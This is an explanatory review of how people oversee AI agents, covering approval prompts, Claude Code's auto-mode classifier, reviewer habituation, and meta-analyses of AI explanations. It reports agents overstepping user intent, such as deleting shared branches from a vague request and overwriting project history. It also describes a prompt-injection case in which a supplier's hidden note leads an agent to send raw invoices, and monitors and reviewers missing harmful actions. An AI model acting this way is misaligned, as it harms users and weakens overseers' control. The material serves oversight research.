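Supervisors have several tools besides approval prompts, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes most of them. A plan preview shows the intended steps before the agent starts, and a stop or takeover button lets the supervisor step in at any time. Activity logs list what the agent has done. One Microsoft tool sends requests for review by email, with a link to a map of the agent's activity. Some developers have added a classifier, a model that decides which actions can go ahead without human approval.

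In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

With manual approval, Claude Code pauses before running a command and shows it to the user. The user can allow it, refuse it or tell Claude Code to stop asking about similar commands. The command alone may not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a command that deletes branches may not show that a colleague still needs one of them.

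In auto mode, simple rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. The deletion command goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive justification can't influence it. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reviews the flagged actions. The classifier should block this command because the request was vague and the deletion permanent. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

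### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while most individual commands are routine and safe.

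A high approval rate can mean that the proposals were good or that the user wasn't paying attention. Suppose five of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. A user who refuses those five and 25 harmless ones they dislike approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but will usually approve all five harmful ones. To tell these users apart, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful, which approval counts don't show. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

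Habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

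Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent work and intervening when necessary. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and users who have turned off approval prompts can object only by interrupting. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

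In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. This evidence is inconclusive because Claude itself sorted the reasons, privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, and the logs can't show how many harmful actions people failed to interrupt.

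Stronger evidence of habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to something familiar, comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the same reviewers' early and late decisions on code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. This suggests that reviewers scrutinized the agents' changes less, but it doesn't show that they approved more faulty code.

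*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information. For example, a prompt to run a program called setup.py doesn't show what the program will do. But people rarely report accidents that a prompt prevented, so these figures don't measure how often prompts work.

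### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

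Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habituation, though people who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers caught just six of the 116 commands it missed. However, the testers worked in an artificial environment and might have checked commands more carefully if their own code had been at risk. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to justify making auto mode the default.

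Better approval prompts may help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

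| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice scenario, the last version shows people a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, with links to the events that support this. People took less time with this version than with the full log. They also caught more harmful requests, but that difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

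People refused far more harmful requests in this study than in Anthropic's experiment, probably in part because half of the requests were harmful and judging them was their only task. At work, harmful requests could be much rarer, and most refusals could then be false alarms. If five of 1,000 requests were harmful, for example, then at the rates in the table, people using the last version would stop about four of them and refuse about 141 harmless ones.

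### Plans and summaries

Oversight built around a plan seems better at preventing mistakes than at helping people catch them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised web agents in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based methods, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible.

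Supervising an agent can still protect people from some mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used web pages designed to manipulate users, doing eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent called Operator. According to Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

Summaries of an agent's log have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm used a web agent for several tasks. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts at it gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had guessed the price of a child's pass, and only three of the six users noticed.

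The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the log. Another 12 employees each judged four of the agent's answers with this screen and four with the ordinary log. Those who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the log. Accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the log. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

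When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new screen (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). Written explanations had a similar effect on puzzle-solvers, making them more confident but not more accurate. The screen put a green tick beside each requirement recorded as met in the agent's log, even if the log was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect these ticks encouraged false confidence.

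People who check the finished work themselves can also miss defects and still be confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, although participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may also have helped. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

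A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came between the failure and the hidden defect. The second result comes from only six people, so a larger study could find a smaller drop.

### Checking 1,000 prompts or 50

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so sending too many actions for approval can reduce safety. For example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful. One reviewer glances at every prompt and catches 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did. Another reviews only 50 actions chosen by a classifier. These include 83% of the harmful ones, the share that Anthropic's classifier caught in a test on real cases. If the second reviewer checks them carefully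 and catches 75.8% of the harmful actions among them, the best rate in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, that amounts to about 63% of all the harmful actions.

| Average per 1,000 actions | Brief check of all 1,000 | Careful check of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the person sees | 5 | 4.15 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Harmful actions approved by the person | 4.3 | 1.0 |
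| Harmful actions nobody checks | 0 | 0.85 |
| Time, at 5 or 33 seconds a prompt | 83 minutes | 28 minutes |

The careful reviewer stops more than four times as many harmful actions as the person who glances at everything, and takes a third of the time. The 75.8% catch rate is probably too high for this setting, since only about four of the 50 prompts are harmful. But even at 30%, the careful reviewer would stop 1.2 harmful actions, which is still more than the other person stops.

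The result depends on how the prompts are selected. Fifty prompts picked at random would include, on average, only 5% of the harmful actions, and the careful reviewer would stop an average of 0.2 harmful actions. Someone who stayed that careful for all 1,000 prompts would stop the most, 3.8, but would need more than nine hours.

If the software blocked all 50 selected actions, it would stop 4.15 harmful ones, more than the careful reviewer does. But it would also block about 46 harmless ones, and the reviewer would allow about 39 of those. In this example, the reviewer's main contribution is to let harmless actions go ahead.

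### Where the classifier goes wrong

The main objection to fewer prompts is that nobody sees the actions a classifier wrongly allows. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out any harm that nobody noticed.

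A stricter classifier would miss fewer of these cases but interrupt more ordinary actions. The fast first check alone missed 6.6% of these cases and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant and might catch such a mistake, much as child-protection screeners had information about families that their model lacked. The experiment with 1,053 testers couldn't measure this advantage well because the researchers had inserted commands unrelated to the testers' own plans.

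Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This isn't a fair test of the two modes because users chose which one to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In addition, a model graded the harm.

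Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

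## What pooled studies say about when explanations help

Research on approval prompts for AI agents is recent, but researchers have tested explanations of AI advice for long enough to run meta-analyses, which pool many experiments into one estimate. Meta-analyses from 2022 and 2026 found that people make much better decisions with explained AI advice than on their own, but barely better than with the same advice and no explanation.

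### From one experiment to a pooled average

A gain of three percentage points may be large on one task and trivial on another, so a meta-analysis first puts every result on the same scale. It divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

For example, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, asked people to predict a person's income from census data. Fifty people who saw an AI's prediction were right 70% of the time on average, and 50 who also saw a rule explaining the prediction were right 73% of the time. The standard deviation was about 10.6 points, so the standardised effect is 3 ÷ 10.6 = 0.28, and the average person with explanations did better than about 61% of those without them. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval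 runs from −0.11 to 0.68, so this experiment alone can't show whether the rules helped.

The analyst then averages the effects, giving more weight to the more precise experiments. Analysts usually assume that the true effect differs between experiments, which limits the weight a large experiment can get. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on dog breeds with 312 people got only about a third more weight than the census experiment with 100. Under the assumption that the true effect is the same everywhere, the dog-breed experiment would have got about three times the weight of the census experiment.

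### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Schemmer and colleagues found 393 articles in February 2022 but could use only nine. Haag's 2026 pooled study of explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used 27. Both studies included only classification tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay, and experiments that tested each version on a different group of people.

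In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Some experiments included explanations and others did not.

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Data | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 33 comparisons, 5,083 people | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
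| Explained AI against no AI | Haag | 38 comparisons, 4,589 people | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against plain AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 11 comparisons, 999 people | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Explained AI against plain AI | Haag | 68 comparisons, 7,706 people | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Person and AI against the person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 370 effects, 106 experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
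| Person and AI against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 370 effects, 106 experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

Only the comparison with AI that gives no explanations isolates what explanations add. If scores varied as much as in the census experiment, an effect of 0.09 would amount to about one percentage point of accuracy. A single experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Most experiments are far smaller, so their results would often seem to conflict even if explanations had the same small benefit everywhere.

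Schemmer and colleagues found no significant benefit over plain AI and Haag found a small one, but their estimates are almost the same. An earlier version of Haag's analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), also gave an estimate of 0.09, based on 14 papers, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. Adding more studies made the estimate more precise but not larger. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations in two of their 11 comparisons, whereas Haag counted them as part of plain AI advice.

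The figure of −0.23 means that, on average, the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Many of the teams had no explanations, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in this figure between teams with explanations and teams without. But that check compares different experiments, which also varied in their tasks and participants, so Haag's comparison is better evidence about explanations. Where the law requires a person to decide, an employer can't choose the AI alone, so the teams' gain of 0.64 over unaided people may matter more.

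### Larger gains in weaker studies

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist from medical research. Its criteria include how researchers assigned people to groups, whom they excluded afterwards and whether they reported results selectively. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

In the low-risk studies, the effect of adding explanations to AI advice was 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14), which could be due to chance. In the high-risk studies, it was 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45). Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer statistically significant.

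An invented example shows how excluding participants can create an apparent gain. Suppose two groups of 100 people, one with explanations and one without, each average 70% accuracy. The researchers then exclude 15 people who skipped the explanations and averaged only 60%. The remaining 85 average almost 72%. Nobody in the other group had an explanation to skip, so its average stays at 70%. Although the explanations had no effect, they now seem to add nearly two percentage points, about twice Haag's pooled effect.

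The link between risk of bias and larger gains is still uncertain. Studies at high risk of bias supplied only nine of the 68 comparisons, and they may have used tasks better suited to explanations. The figures for the middle group are also inconsistent, because Haag reports an effect of 0.11 with p = .02 but a confidence interval that includes zero.

### Does the type of explanation matter?

Compared with plain AI advice, feature attributions changed performance by 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), similar examples by 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals by −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). The differences between these types could easily be due to chance (p = .49), and Haag concludes that the type of explanation doesn't systematically affect performance.

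That conclusion is a little too strong. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a useful benefit or noticeable harm. The categories are also broad. Haag grouped the rules in the census experiment with counterfactuals, although those rules list the facts that keep a prediction the same, while a counterfactual describes a change that would reverse it. Designers have no reason from these results to prefer one type in general, but a particular explanation could still suit a particular task.

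Explanations that lead to similar accuracy can also differ in ways that matter for safety. The two explanations in the food experiment would look about equally good in a meta-analysis of accuracy, although people caught more of the AI's mistakes with one than with the other.

### What an average leaves out

Alufaisan and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same kind of rules, in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. This time people did worse with explanations, predicting correctly 60.0% of the time compared with 63.9% without them. Schemmer and colleagues calculated the effect as −0.55. The average of that and the 0.28 from the census experiment is about −0.13, which is far from both results.

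To show how much results vary, Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. For AI with explanations compared with AI without them, it runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so a bank relying on this analysis couldn't tell whether explanations would help or harm its staff.

Haag's larger analysis gives less support for large effects, and suggests that explanations were neither very helpful nor very harmful in most of the experiments so far. About half of the variation between its results was more than chance would produce, but most of that excess came from five comparisons. Without them, the share fell to 15% and the average benefit was 0.10. This doesn't prove that the effect is the same everywhere, because removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

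Differences between tasks can also be misleading. Schemmer and colleagues found that people given AI advice with explanations outperformed unaided people by 0.72 on text but only 0.01 on tables of data. Because the unaided people had no AI advice, the advice alone may account for this difference. Seven of the eight comparisons with tables also involved predicting what defendants would do, so the task may have mattered more than the format.

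The relative skill of the person and the AI made a clearer difference. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with the study of descriptions of AI behaviour mentioned earlier:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
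| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. An employer could therefore learn more by testing its staff and its AI separately than by comparing types of explanation. However, this finding concerns AI advice in general. They suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

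The pooled experiments also differ from most of the high-risk work described so far. Schemmer and colleagues and Haag both left out experiments in which the same people tried several versions, as they did in the fraud and melanoma experiments. Haag's review covers feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples, so it offers little evidence about the written reasons that language models now produce.

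### Checking the answer, and what it costs

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the AI's answer. An AI that solves a maze can draw its route, and anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. A feature attribution for a loan usually doesn't allow such a check. The loan officer learns that debt raised the estimate by 9 points, but not whether the applicant will repay.

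This could explain why the pooled benefit is so small. Most explanations of predictions describe how the model reached its answer, but a model can follow its usual method and still be wrong about a particular case.

Even when people can check an answer, they may decide it isn't worth the trouble. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments in which a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard enough that checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money was at stake. The researchers suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking easier.

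Suppose a benefits officer needs 20 minutes to assess an application, and an AI recommends refusal because the applicant earns too much. If the AI points to the payslip on page 14, the officer can check the figure in one minute. If it only lists income as the most influential input, the officer would have to search the file to check the figure, and may accept the recommendation without doing so.

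But checking the payslip confirms only the reason the AI gave. If a letter on page 60 shows that the job ended last month, the refusal is wrong even though the income figure is correct. In a maze, by contrast, a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is certain to be right. In much high-risk work, people can easily check the stated reason but not the decision, so results from mazes may be too optimistic. People may also skip an easy check, as most of the trivia players did when they had links to sources.

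### Whether people read the explanation

An explanation can't help someone who doesn't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction to participants in one of the explanations, telling them to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it.

The instruction was part of an online experiment in which people predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 cases, the 283 participants in the analysis gave an initial answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had influenced it, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

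Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases, but they didn't ignore the explanations. They took about twice as long with highlights as people who had no explanation, three times as long with a bar chart and four times as long with text. They were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% after, which was about as accurate as the AI, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases. People who answered quickly did no worse than those who took longer, perhaps because they spent more time on the hard cases.

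The 87% figure exaggerates the problem because the hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which everyone who saw it had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. Across the experiment, people spent about 46% less time on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. That is a sensible way to save effort, but when a person and an AI make the same mistake, the explanation may be the only remaining clue, and people are least likely to study it then.

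### When people read the reasons instead of the schedule

An explanation can also draw people's attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The system suggested changes to a shift schedule, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift was likely to have too many staff. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, in varying order.

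| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of seven (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Both shifts in attention were statistically significant, but the changes in acceptance and confidence could easily be due to chance. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people used the explanations as reassurance instead of checking the schedule themselves. The explanations were short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing", which a manager can verify only by looking at the schedule.

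The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive. Extra text takes time to read, so it would lower the schedule's share of viewing time even if people checked the schedule as carefully as before. Average time on the schedule fell from 124 seconds to 104, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute viewing times. They also didn't measure whether the accepted suggestions were good. Managers may have checked less and missed problems, or the explanations may have saved them time by showing them where to look. Three participants didn't notice the explanations, which would have weakened any effect.

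Most participants nonetheless liked the explanations, and several said that they trusted the advice more.

### Whether people can act on it

The same study shows that relevant information can still be hard to use. In another task, the system forecast how many nurses each shift would need and how many would be absent. Some versions surrounded the forecast line with a shaded band, which was wider when the forecast was less certain.

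Many participants looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even with a note explaining how to read it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.94 at finding the days that needed action, but only 0.31 at finding the days when the absence forecast was least certain. They were also less confident in their decisions with the band than without it, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 5.0.

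One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty. Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when the absence forecast was very uncertain. The system could have suggested this itself and left the manager to decide whether the ward could afford it. A fraud analyst who can escalate a doubtful order can also act on uncertainty, but a loan officer who must approve or refuse on the spot has no obvious use for knowing that a score is uncertain. Whether an explanation is useful therefore depends partly on the choices the employer allows.

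### What a short accuracy test can't measure

The pooled results don't show that employers should give staff the AI's advice without explanations, because explanations also have purposes that these experiments were not designed to test. They might help people learn over months, let an applicant challenge a refusal, help establish who was responsible for a mistake, or reveal a fault in the model. An explanation that adds nothing to accuracy in a half-hour experiment could still be worthwhile for any of these reasons, but the evidence for each is uneven.

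Most experiments give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten studies gave feedback on the correct answers.

Teams of a person and an AI that had explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). Teams that had both tended to do better than the better of the two alone, by 0.30, but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

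This is the most promising evidence in favour of explanations, but it is weak. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 of the 370 effects. No study gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have used easier tasks. Feedback also isn't always enough. The physicians who tested an imaginary drug saw every patient's outcome and still believed the AI's meaningless labels, though they were not given explanations.

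Learning when to trust an AI is also different from learning to do the job better. To measure the second, researchers would have to test people without the AI. Haag excluded experiments that gave explanations only after a task to help people with the next one, so the pooled accuracy figures barely measure this benefit. In many high-risk jobs, useful feedback would also arrive slowly.

The meta-analyses measure the decisions of people who use the AI, so they can't show whether explanations help the people affected by those decisions. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation rests on the idea that they do. In the invented loan example, an applicant who learned that her debts had counted against her could appeal on the grounds that her car loan was about to end. But if the bank told her only that she would need to cut her monthly payments to €450, she might accept the refusal and wait.

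Researchers could test this with old refusals known to be mistaken. They could give some people in the applicant's position an explanation and others only the decision, then count how many in each group found the mistake. They would also need to include correct refusals, because an explanation that prompted everyone to appeal would not help anyone tell mistaken refusals from correct ones. None of the experiments described here ran such a test.

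A record of what the AI recommended and why could support accountability by helping an inspector reconstruct a decision, but the available evidence is mostly about how explanations can mislead. Rollwagen and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can make a system seem fairer even when it is unfair. The job-related highlights in the biography experiment had a similar effect. An inspector who relied on such explanations could clear a biased system. Also keeping the inputs, the recommendation and the final decision would be safer, because someone could later compare outcomes across many people.

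Experiments have tested more directly whether explanations help people find faults. Data scientists using charts missed most of the faults hidden in census data, heatmaps did little to protect doctors from a biased model, and auditors got mixed results from tools for reading language models' internal activity.

The potential benefit is large, however, because a developer has to find a fault only once. Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions a year and a fault makes 2% of them wrong. Fixing the fault would prevent 2,000 mistakes a year, twice as many as a one-percentage-point gain in accuracy among the staff who use the model. Explanations that rarely reveal a fault might therefore still be worth giving to developers and auditors, but not necessarily to loan officers.
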